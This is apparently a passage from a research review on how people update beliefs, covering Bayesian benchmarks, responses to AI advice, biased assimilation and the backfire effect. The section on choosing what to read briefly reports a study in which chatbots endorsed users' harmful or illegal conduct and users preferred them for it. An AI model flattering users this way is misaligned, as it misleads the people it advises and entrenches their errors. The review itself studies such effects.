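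Much of the shortfall comes from how people handle quantity. After a single draw, the average c was 0.70, and 0.86 in the paid experiments. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how badly people can do with more. They described two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one-third. Different groups then learned of different draws from one of the decks:

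| Cards drawn | Correct probability of the mostly-*a* deck | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

People responded to the proportion of *a* cards, which was the same each time, and ignored how many cards there were. In other experiments, people took sample size into account, but much less than they should have. If people treat arguments like cards, then after a chatbot has made three arguments for a claim and none against, thirty more arguments for it will persuade them less than Bayes' rule implies.

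### Weak evidence gets too much weight

None of the more than 500 conditions from older experiments listed in Benjamin's survey used a signal with an accuracy (how often it points to the truth) below 0.60. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) included weaker signals in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people that a computer had chosen one of two decks with equal probability, gave them the exact make-up of both, showed them one card, and asked for the probability that each deck had been chosen. The card's accuracy ranged from barely above 0.50 to 0.95.

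When accuracy was above two-thirds, people under-reacted, as in earlier work. Between 0.60 and two-thirds they were about right. Below 0.60 they over-reacted, and they treated the weakest cards as if they were twice as informative as they were. If S is the correct weight of a card in natural log-odds, the average person behaved as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

According to the formula, people give a card with an accuracy of 0.51 about 1.9 times its proper weight, and one with an accuracy of 0.90 about 0.73 times. They give a card its proper weight when its accuracy is 0.64. The messages in the running example have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.60, so they are near the strength at which people come closest to Bayes' rule.

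Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people have only a rough sense of how informative a signal is, so they pull their estimate towards a moderate value. This leads them to overestimate how informative weak signals are and underestimate strong ones. In support of this explanation, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, as did people with more practice at the task.

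The same pattern appeared in sports betting and in options on the American stock market, where much more money was at stake. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a day's news, so the researchers relied on the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, by as much as her uncertainty falls. Market prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative, and too little as the outcome approached. Prices also reflect how traders feel about risk, so this evidence is less direct than that from the card experiment.

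This result means that researchers studying AI influence cannot assume people always update too little. Many of the points a chatbot makes are weak evidence, and users may give each of them more weight than it deserves. But the card players knew exactly how informative each card was, whereas a chatbot's user rarely knows how often the chatbot would make the same argument for a false claim.

### Advice from an AI of unknown accuracy

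Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied that more realistic situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the evidence). They showed 377 American adults 160 photographs of faces, half of people over 21 and half under. For each face, participants gave a probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus. Excluding the few rounds in which time ran out, the researchers collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the announcement.

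Half the participants learned nothing about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time overall, and how often it was right for each age group. This information made little difference to how people updated.

People with extreme beliefs moved much further when the AI's advice contradicted them than when it confirmed them. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 changed their estimate by an average of less than one percentage point when the AI agreed, but lowered it from an average of 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI disagreed. Those who had put the probability at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after hearing "More likely Over 21". But people who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points.

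People kept their original answer in 78.6% of cases. When they did change it, they moved towards the AI's advice about nine times in ten, so they moved against it in only 1.9% of all cases. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.2%, but most would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 76.3% of the time.

Bayes' rule predicts a different pattern. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. That answer should move someone from 0.025 to 0.07, or from 0.45 to 0.69. Participants moved about seven times as far as they should have at the extreme and a third as far as they should have near the middle, so no single value of c can correct both errors.

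People at the extreme have more room to move on a probability scale. Someone at 0.025 can move up by 0.975, while someone at 0.45 can move up by 0.55. This explains only part of why people at the extreme moved further, because they covered about 30% of the distance available to them and those near the middle covered about 15%. Extreme answers may also overstate how sure people were. The median first answer took four seconds, and a person who drags a slider to zero on a hunch can easily abandon that answer.

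### Rules that need no likelihood ratio

Kovach and colleagues compared three explanations. One of them, the quasi-Bayesian rule, is Grether's rule with an added bias towards one of the two answers. Their best fit had a c of 0.51 and a d of 0.78, so by this measure people used about half of the information in the advice.

Under the contraction rule, a person has a typical belief in mind for each recommendation and moves a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to that belief. The rule does not use likelihood ratios. In the fitted version, "More likely Over 21" stands for a probability of 0.85, and she moves 30% of the way from her prior to 0.85.

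Under inertial updating, a person changes her belief only as far as the advice seems to require. "More likely Over 21" literally means a probability of at least 0.50. If her estimate is already above that, she doesn't change it. If it is below, she moves part of the way to 0.50, with a best fit of 56% of the distance. In a more flexible version, the threshold for "more likely" can vary from person to person, and the average threshold for "over" was 0.68.

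The table shows the updated beliefs each rule predicts for three hypothetical people who hear "More likely Over 21". The bottom row gives the approximate answers of real participants with similar starting beliefs.

| Rule | From 0.025 | From 0.45 | From 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Contraction | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
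| Inertial, threshold of 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Inertial, fitted threshold | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Participants | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The quasi-Bayesian rule fails mainly in the left-hand column, where people moved most. Multiplying very small odds by a modest number leaves them small, so the rule predicts the least movement in probability there. Contraction and inertial updating instead predict that people move more the further they start from the position the AI supports. One flaw of contraction is that it predicts a very confident person will become less confident when the AI agrees with her.

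Across all participants, the quasi-Bayesian rule captured 42% of the variation predictable from the prior and the advice. Contraction and the simple inertial rule each captured about 91%, and the flexible inertial rule captured 95%. The simple inertial rule has only one adjustable number, compared with three for the quasi-Bayesian rule and four for contraction, so flexibility does not explain its success. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers allowed for the possibility that some people who reported a belief of zero or one actually held a less extreme belief.

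Individuals varied much more than the averages suggest. In a direct comparison, the quasi-Bayesian rule predicted 38% of participants better than the flexible inertial rule did. A simulation that gives everyone the inertial rule would therefore be wrong about a large minority of people.

A Bayesian could also object that the test assumes advice carries the same weight for every photograph. Someone looking at what seems to be a child may think an AI would say "over 21" only if it had noticed something she had missed, and she would then be right to give the advice extra weight. Kovach and colleagues accept that if the likelihood ratio can vary freely with the photograph, Bayes' rule can fit almost any change of belief. It still implies that someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero or one can never change it, but participants did. The experiment counts most clearly against the simple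 Bayesian user that researchers tend to put in simulations, who gives each message a fixed weight.

It is less clear how far the results apply to persuasion. The AI gave a verdict without reasons, and the task was to judge a stranger's age from a photograph. Political convictions can be tied to a person's friendships and values in a way that such a judgment is not.

The pattern may not be specific to AI. Kovach and colleagues also replotted data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and others, who gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People updated in much the same way under both labels.

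### Learning how far to trust an AI

Users also form beliefs about the AI itself, which influence how much weight they give its next message. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through three sets of ten questions. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning problems and 90% of the questions about images. After each question, participants saw the correct answer, then estimated the probability that the AI would get the next one right.

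In the Bayesian benchmark, a prior is equivalent to a number of imagined past observations. If someone estimates the AI's accuracy at 0.60, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, one more correct answer should raise her estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. The researchers estimated this firmness by asking participants beforehand how they would react to a right or a wrong answer. On average, participants then changed their estimates 0.52 times as much as they would have under the benchmark.

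Participants also carried expectations about the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a person may reasonably expect one system's abilities to be related, even though they weren't in this experiment.

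*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the data behind the half-speed result and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Among those that did change, the average step was 0.95 of the Bayesian one. The overall average of half the Bayesian step therefore does not describe a typical response, because it combines many reports that did not change with fewer that moved by roughly the right amount.

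Leaving out the zeros, where people didn't move the slider, probably raised the average, and the researchers treat the figure as descriptive. It therefore doesn't show that people are nearly Bayesian once they pay attention. People may also leave the slider unchanged because they changed their minds only slightly, tend to round their answers, or are bored by the twentieth question.

Forecasts depend on whether the same people ignore the evidence each time. If they do, a long campaign could fully persuade some people and have no effect on others, whereas if everyone ignores some of the evidence at random, the whole population learns slowly. The data suggest something in between. People whose reported beliefs didn't change in one task were more likely to show no change in another, but many showed no change in only one of the three tasks.

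Professionals can underuse AI advice too. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others, which Kovach and colleagues summarise, radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of disease alongside chest X-rays. They gave the estimate too little weight, and on average it did not improve their performance. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same image. That error, by itself, would lead them to give the estimate too much weight.

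People may behave differently in a working hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, though large differences between radiologists remained. One possible reason for the fall is that they came to trust the AI more. But the study recorded diagnoses rather than probabilities, so it cannot show whether they came to give the AI the right weight.

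### Where the approximation is good enough

When people have no stake in the answer, Bayes' rule predicts the direction of their updates well. It predicts the size fairly well when they receive one piece of evidence of known accuracy, with a likelihood ratio between about 1.5 and 2. When the evidence is stronger, or a lot of it arrives at once, researchers should expect people to update much less than the rule predicts, and Grether's c is a simple correction. When an AI of unknown accuracy gives only a verdict, Bayes' rule gets both the pattern and the size of updates wrong, and inertial updating is a better starting point.

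In a long-range forecast, base-rate neglect matters more than conservative updating, because it can prevent certainty and not just delay it. If a person applies Grether's rule after every message, a d below 1 shrinks the effect of all the earlier messages each time. With a c of 1, a d of 0.8 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for every message, her log-odds settle at 0.41/(1 − 0.8), or about 2, which is a probability of 0.88.

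Under inertial updating, the limit is even lower. A person who starts out giving a claim a probability of 0.20 and keeps hearing that it is "more likely true" would move to 0.37, 0.44, and then 0.47, but never pass 0.50. Kovach and colleagues gave only one recommendation per photograph, so they could not test whether this limit holds in practice.

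## Do people accept only the evidence that suits them?

Many psychologists and political scientists have concluded that when people care about a subject, such as the death penalty or gun laws, they accept the evidence that suits them and find fault with the rest. Experiments confirm that people find fault with unwelcome evidence, but also show that it usually changes their minds a little anyway.

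### The death penalty experiment

The classic experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, the student went through four steps:

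1. She read a card with the result, and rated how far it had changed her views on a scale from −8 to 8.
2. She read about the method and its critics, then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was.
3. She wrote an essay explaining her ratings.
4. She rated again how far her views had changed.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the results. On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for convincingness and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

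Lord and colleagues found that people rate evidence by whether they agree with it. They also found polarisation, meaning that the two sides end up further apart after reading the same evidence. Later writers often conflate these findings, but the first does not imply the second, because a reader can call a study shoddy and still learn something from it.

After reading only the result cards, students on both sides said that each study had moved them toward its finding. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 after the deterrence study, and 0.7 and 0.9 points in the opposite direction after the study against deterrence. Each side gave more weight to the study it liked, as biased assimilation predicts, but still gave the other some weight. Supporters did not say that the study against deterrence had made them favor the death penalty more until they had read the criticisms and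 written their essays.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

### Asking people how much they have changed

A student who is asked how far her views have moved has to remember what she thought before and compare it with what she thinks now. She may just use the question to declare which side she is on, especially if she has just written an essay defending it. Researchers can instead ask for her attitude before and after the reading, in the same words, and subtract the first answer from the second.

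Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how widely polarisation occurs. People again rated essays higher when they agreed with them, and on the death penalty they again reported moving apart. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found that the two sides polarised. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) called genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence, and distinguished it from a person with no opinion forming a moderate one. Both can be right, since a few people may become more extreme while the average does not.

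Measuring attitudes before and after people read something is still not enough to show how the reading changed them. Researchers who pick people for their extreme answers should expect milder answers the second time, whatever those people read in between, because some of them first gave answers more extreme than their usual views. That drift could hide real polarisation. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), 187 undergraduates read one-sided information about the death penalty. Opponents became significantly less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. These tests compared each group only with its own earlier answers, so the drift makes the results harder to interpret.

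The solution is a comparison group that reads something else. Lord and colleagues had none, because all 48 students read both studies. Guess and Coppock question what this design can show, although they got the same result when they repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The reported shifts were even larger than in the original, at 2.6 points in favour among supporters and 3.1 against among opponents.

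### What happens when chance decides who reads what

The 118 people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned each person two reports on the death penalty to read. Each report found that executions reduce crime, that they increase it, or that the data are inconclusive. Some participants therefore read two reports on the same side, and the researchers could compare them with people who read one from each side. The experiment had 686 participants, according to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several figures without changing any conclusion.

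A second experiment used videos about raising the minimum wage, with 1,169 people recruited online. The third took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs from an invented study showing that states with strict gun laws have fewer gun deaths and injuries, others saw graphs showing the reverse, and a control group saw no graphs.

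The table gives the average effects, adjusted for participants' background and, in the two online experiments, their earlier answers. The effects for the gun laws are relative to the control group, and those for the other topics are relative to people who saw one message from each side. The death penalty figures are per report.

| Question | Opponents, evidence for (unwelcome) | Opponents, evidence against (welcome) | Supporters, evidence for (welcome) | Supporters, evidence against (unwelcome) |
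| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +2 | −3 | +1 | −7 |
| Best minimum wage (dollars an hour) | +0.60 | −0.70 | +1.40 | −1.70 |
| Favour raising the minimum wage (1–7) | +0.77 | −0.13 | +0.35 | −0.48 |
| Death penalty reduces crime (1–7) | +0.31 | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Favour the death penalty (1–7) | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.33 |

Every effect in the table is in the direction of the evidence, although some are too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of evidence had a detectable effect on a further measure, which combined several questions about gun policy.

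Guess and Coppock emphasise the direction in which people moved, but how far they moved also bears on biased assimilation. In eight of the ten possible comparisons, unwelcome evidence moved people further than welcome evidence did. Part of the reason may be that people near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to go higher, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Still, biased assimilation predicts the opposite pattern. In the version of it used earlier, a person multiplies each message's weight by her current probability, so someone at 0.80 should move about three and a half times as far as someone at 0.20 after the same supportive message. But on whether the death penalty reduces crime, supporters moved less than half as far as opponents.

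The last two rows also show that beliefs and attitudes can change by different amounts. Replacing two reports against deterrence with two reports for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The same change raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents, some of whom may have had moral objections.

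### Parallel updating

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, draws on 23 survey experiments to argue that people normally update in parallel. This means that people who start on opposite sides move in the same direction and by similar amounts, so they change their minds without coming closer together. A typical newspaper article or video moves opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

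In one experiment, some participants read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax of 14.5%, and others read nothing. The article raised support for a flat tax among both Republicans and Democrats. In an online sample of 860 people, the effects on a seven-point scale were 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, they were 0.52 and 0.29, though the effect for Democrats was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

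Online, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, and given the standard errors, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock grants that such gaps occur but thinks they seldom matter politically. That may be true of one article, but a factor of two could matter a great deal in a forecast that adds up the effects of many messages. The evidence that groups move in the same direction is much stronger than the evidence that they move by the same amount.

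Coppock also excludes news about which group supports a policy from the claim. Such news can push people apart. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less favourable. Many real messages contain both an argument and such a signal, including Paul's article, which identified its author as a Republican.

Bayes' rule predicts parallel updating when people with different priors agree on how informative a message is. But conservative updating produces the same pattern, and so does the first message under satiation.

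### Distrust can look like bias

People rate unwelcome evidence badly even if it changes their minds. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how she weighs the evidence, but someone with no such wish could give the same ratings.

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that it deters murder, and an opponent gives it 0.20. Both read a study that finds no deterrence. Before reading it, each thinks there is a 50% chance that the study is sound. A sound study gets the answer right 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it right 50% of the time.

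The supporter expects a sound study to find no deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and an unsound study to find no deterrence with probability 0.5. After she sees this result, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or 0.34, that the study is sound. For the opponent, the same calculation gives 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or 0.60.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
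| Study is sound, before seeing the result | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Study is sound, after seeing the result | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Death penalty deters, before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Death penalty deters, after | 0.63 | 0.10 |

They disagree about the quality of the study, much as the Stanford students did, yet both move towards its conclusion. They move equally far in log-odds, because both use a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 against deterrence. Both want only to be right. The supporter doubts the study for the same reason that a doctor doubts a test result that contradicts everything else she knows about a patient.

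Unequal changes in belief would not prove motivated reasoning either. If the supporter has caught this institute making mistakes before, she might give its study only a 0.1 chance of being sound. The study's likelihood ratio then falls to 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, and her belief drops only from 0.80 to 0.77. To an observer, she looks like someone who refuses to listen. She may have been quick to notice the institute's mistakes because she disliked its conclusions, but a calculation with Bayes' rule starts from her distrust and doesn't explain it.

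A record of accuracy should make an AI more persuasive to people who discount it because they doubt its accuracy, but it will help much less with people who discount it because they dislike its conclusions.

Researchers often compare how people treat information that suits their politics with how they treat information that doesn't. *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), by the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, points out that Democrats and Republicans also hold different prior beliefs. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of what people want to be true with the effect of what they already think is true.

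In *Bayesian or Biased?* (2020), the same three researchers asked Americans for the probability that various political claims were true, gave them evidence of limited but known reliability, and asked again. They could then compare each answer with the one Bayes' rule required. They mainly wanted to know whether people who are good at analytic thinking use it to defend their side. They found little sign of that, and the better analytic thinkers gave answers closer to the Bayesian ones.

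In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that removed the influence of prior beliefs. Participants answered factual questions, such as what a crime rate was, with a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the truth was higher or lower than their answer, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always tells the truth or one that never does.

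A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. She thinks "higher" has a probability of 0.5 whether the source is truthful or lying, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Bayesian updating therefore can't explain a tendency to trust the more agreeable message. Thaler found that people put more trust in messages that favoured their own party's view on several political topics, including immigration, crime and gun laws.

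This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the 1979 ratings, provided that people's guesses were their midpoints. Someone who thinks the truth is higher than the number she typed has an unbiased reason to believe the message "higher". The finding also concerns trust in a source. It is compatible with Guess and Coppock's results, because a bias in judging sources can make people update less without stopping them from updating.

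### When the evidence comes from an AI

University of Michigan researchers reported in September 2026 that people discounted an AI that disagreed with them. This fits both explanations, and people could discount the AI and still change their beliefs a good deal.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* measured that movement. Each of its 304 participants judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest at 50. After reading an AI's response they could move the slider again. The researchers sorted the results into five types:

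| What the participant did | Share of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Flip: switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement: already agreed, and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening: still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Deviation: moved against the AI | 19.3% |

The AI opposed the participant's first answer in about 43% of cases. The shares in the table therefore imply that, when the AI disagreed with them, participants flipped their answer about half the time and weakened it another fifth of the time. These changes are much larger than those in the survey experiments. Most participants were probably not defending a conviction. The factual claims were deliberately not common knowledge, and participants earned a bonus for accuracy only on those claims. On matters of opinion, participants moved an average of 10.9 points towards the AI, compared with 15.4 on factual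 claims. Participants who started with stronger beliefs also moved less.

Many of the deviations that look like resistance were misunderstandings. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, and 75% of those cases ended as deviations, compared with 13% of the rest. Measured against the side participants thought the AI had taken, the share of deviations fell to 12.2%. Deviations were also more common after hesitant responses (22.7%) than after neutral or confident ones (about 17.5%).

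Nobody knows how many of the remaining deviations the AI caused. Every trial included an AI message, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have moved the slider slightly if asked twice without one. Some of the reinforcement may be the same kind of random movement in the other direction.

In other studies, people hardly change their minds. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assigned 266 people to debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or to read a fixed statement. One topic was whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. This is weak evidence that people reject unwelcome arguments, because a chatbot that keeps moving towards someone's view soon stops arguing against it.

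How much people change their minds also depends on the topic. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people discussed false or unsupported beliefs with GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. They became less certain of all the beliefs associated with Democrats, and of all those associated with Republicans except the ones about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The effect did not seem to depend on whether participants thought they were talking to an expert, a layperson or ChatGPT, which counts against trust in the source as the main reason for it.

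People may also look for faults less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds, either posing as a person or identifying itself as an AI. Participants argued less when the AI identified itself, apparently because they thought it could not be persuaded, and it changed their minds more. When participants were told that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more, and its advantage over the AI posing as a person shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants could only read a message. How hard people defend a belief thus depends partly on whether they think arguing is worth the effort, so if a study using one-way messages finds that people discount what an AI says, the finding may not apply to conversations.

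### Choosing what to read

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose what participants read. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid unwelcome evidence, and Guess and Coppock give this as one reason their results might not generalise. In the studies of media use they cite, partisan Facebook users preferred news that agreed with them but also saw and read a large amount that didn't.

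A chatbot can select the evidence that suits its user. Stanford (2026) reports a study in which chatbots giving advice on personal conflicts often endorsed what the user had done, even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became more convinced that they were right and preferred the agreeable AI. A person who updates in parallel with everyone else can still grow more extreme if most of the messages she receives support her side. Researchers who simulate such a user therefore need to model which messages she receives separately from how she weighs them. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of the chatbot's selection for biased assimilation.

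## Does contrary evidence make people dig in?

A correction backfires when it leaves someone believing a falsehood more strongly than if nobody had corrected her. This differs from discounting unwelcome evidence, because a person who discounts evidence still learns something from it. In 2010 two political scientists reported an experiment in which corrections seemed to backfire, and many journalists concluded that correcting people was pointless or counterproductive. Researchers have since looked for the effect in much larger samples and have rarely found it.

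Psychologists distinguish two kinds of backfire effect. A worldview backfire occurs when a correction threatens a belief that matters to someone, and defending it leaves them more convinced. A familiarity backfire can occur even when the belief doesn't matter to them. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) gives the example of a correction saying that apricot seeds do not cure cancer. A reader may later remember the link between apricot seeds and cancer but forget the "not". The worry is reasonable because people tend to believe statements they have encountered before, a well-established tendency called the illusory truth effect.

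### The weapons that were never found

The first experiment in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) took place in late 2005 with 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news story about a campaign speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story also described the Duelfer Report, which had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and an active programme to make them, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons right before American forces arrived.

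Among students who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among conservatives, 32% agreed without it and 64% with it.

The sample included only 33 conservatives, so the doubling depends on the answers of four or five people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 32-point rise is about 0 to 65 points.

Nyhan and Reifler thought that the conservatives had mentally argued against the correction and, in doing so, had brought to mind more reasons for their original view than they had started with. The researchers doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, because a reader who distrusts a source should ignore its claim rather than move further from it. In Bayesian terms, ordinary distrust brings the likelihood ratio down to 1 but no lower.

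The question's wording suggests another explanation, in which nobody digs in. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.30 to Iraq having had weapons and got rid of them in time, 0.50 to it having had weapons that the Americans would find, and 0.20 to it having had none. She then reads that investigators found nothing, which rules out the second possibility and scales the other two up to 0.60 and 0.40. Her belief that Iraq had weapons has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, as it should, but her belief in the questionnaire's statement, that Iraq had weapons and got rid of them in time, has doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. Nobody knows whether any student reasoned this way, and many had probably heard the news long before they read the story.

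In the spring of 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and more topics. This time the Iraq correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the question was simpler and that the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war. A correction about taxes did backfire. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who did. A third correction, explaining that Bush had only limited federal funding for stem cell research and had not banned it, worked on moderates and conservatives but hardly changed liberals' minds. A further test, on a claim from a Michael Moore film, produced no notable results.

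Backfire appeared in two of the five tests, both times among conservatives. The students' reactions did not differ detectably between stories labeled as coming from the New York Times and those labeled as coming from Fox News, though the students may have overlooked the name at the top of the page.

### Larger samples

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) set out to map which issues make liberals dig in when corrected and which make conservatives do so. They told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that they had picked the most controversial politicians and statements they could find and run experiments at the height of the presidential primaries. An early version of the paper covered 8,100 people and 36 topics. Only the correction about weapons in Iraq backfired, and only when the researchers used a convoluted question. The backfire disappeared with a simpler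 question, as one would expect if the wording had caused it. The final version covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and Wood and Porter report that no correction backfired.

Their participants accepted a correction more readily when it embarrassed the other party, a pattern called biased assimilation. The corrections changed what people believed but did not measurably change which policies they supported.

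In 2015, Nyhan and Reifler reported another backfire, this time among people who were very worried about the side effects of vaccines. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated that experiment. According to the review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, it used identical methods and questions and found no sign of backfire. Guess and Coppock's experiments on gun laws, the minimum wage and the death penalty also found no backfire.

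Nyhan and Reifler welcomed the challenge. Nyhan accepted Wood and Porter's paper for a conference panel he was chairing, sent them notes, and publicised the work. The four then ran two experiments together during the 2016 presidential campaign, using journalists' fact-checks of claims by Donald Trump. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him. Guidance for practitioners had also changed by 2020, when Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* advised against withholding corrections for fear of backfire. The same finding should encourage people who spread falsehoods, because unwelcome falsehoods are no more likely to backfire than unwelcome facts.

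The evidence for familiarity backfire is no stronger. The most cited evidence is an unpublished 2007 study in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine viewed vaccination less favourably than people who never saw it. A direct replication failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a later vaccine study that had found backfire, and added a leaflet that listed only the myths, labelled as myths, because a correction without facts should be especially likely to backfire. It still did not reproduce the effect.

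A correction might do more harm when it introduces people to a falsehood they have never heard. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* first found a small backfire of this kind, so the researchers preregistered a second experiment to test whether it would recur. Overall, their experiments showed that such corrections generally did not strengthen belief in the falsehood. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 1,156 people, who read corrections of false claims without having seen the claims first. The corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week.

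The third experiment by Prike and colleagues had less clear results. When people doubted the correction, it backfired as measured by answers in their own words, but not by rating scales. An earlier team had found that similar corrections backfired, and Prike and colleagues suspect this was because those corrections sounded odd. People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for bringing something up, so if a neighbour tells you, unprompted, that he did not poison your dog, you may start to wonder whether he did. Prike and colleagues did not vary how odd their own corrections sounded, so they could not test this idea.

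### Noise that looks like backfire

Measurement error can make a message appear to backfire on people who are learning from it. Suppose a message moves everyone 3 points towards its position on a scale from 0 to 100. People seldom give exactly the same answer twice, because they guess, have no settled view, or put the slider in a slightly different place. If this noise gives the change in people's answers an SD of 15 points, each person's measured change is 3 plus a random number that averages zero. The measured change is negative whenever the random number is below −3, which is a fifth of an SD below its average. About 42% of a bell-shaped distribution lies below that point, so a researcher who counts individuals would wrongly conclude that the message had backfired on about 42% of them.

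Random error with an SD of about 11 points in each answer is enough to produce an SD of 15, so participants need not be careless. The table shows how many people would appear to move away from the message under other assumptions.

| True movement towards the message, for everyone | Noise SD of 5 | Noise SD of 15 | Noise SD of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 points | 27% | 42% | 45% |
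| 10 points | 2% | 25% | 34% |

Real figures are usually lower, because many people repeat their first answer exactly and so count as not having moved.

Counting individuals is also a poor way to detect backfire when it happens. If one person in ten really moved 3 points away from the message and everyone else moved 3 points towards it, the 42% would rise only to 44%.

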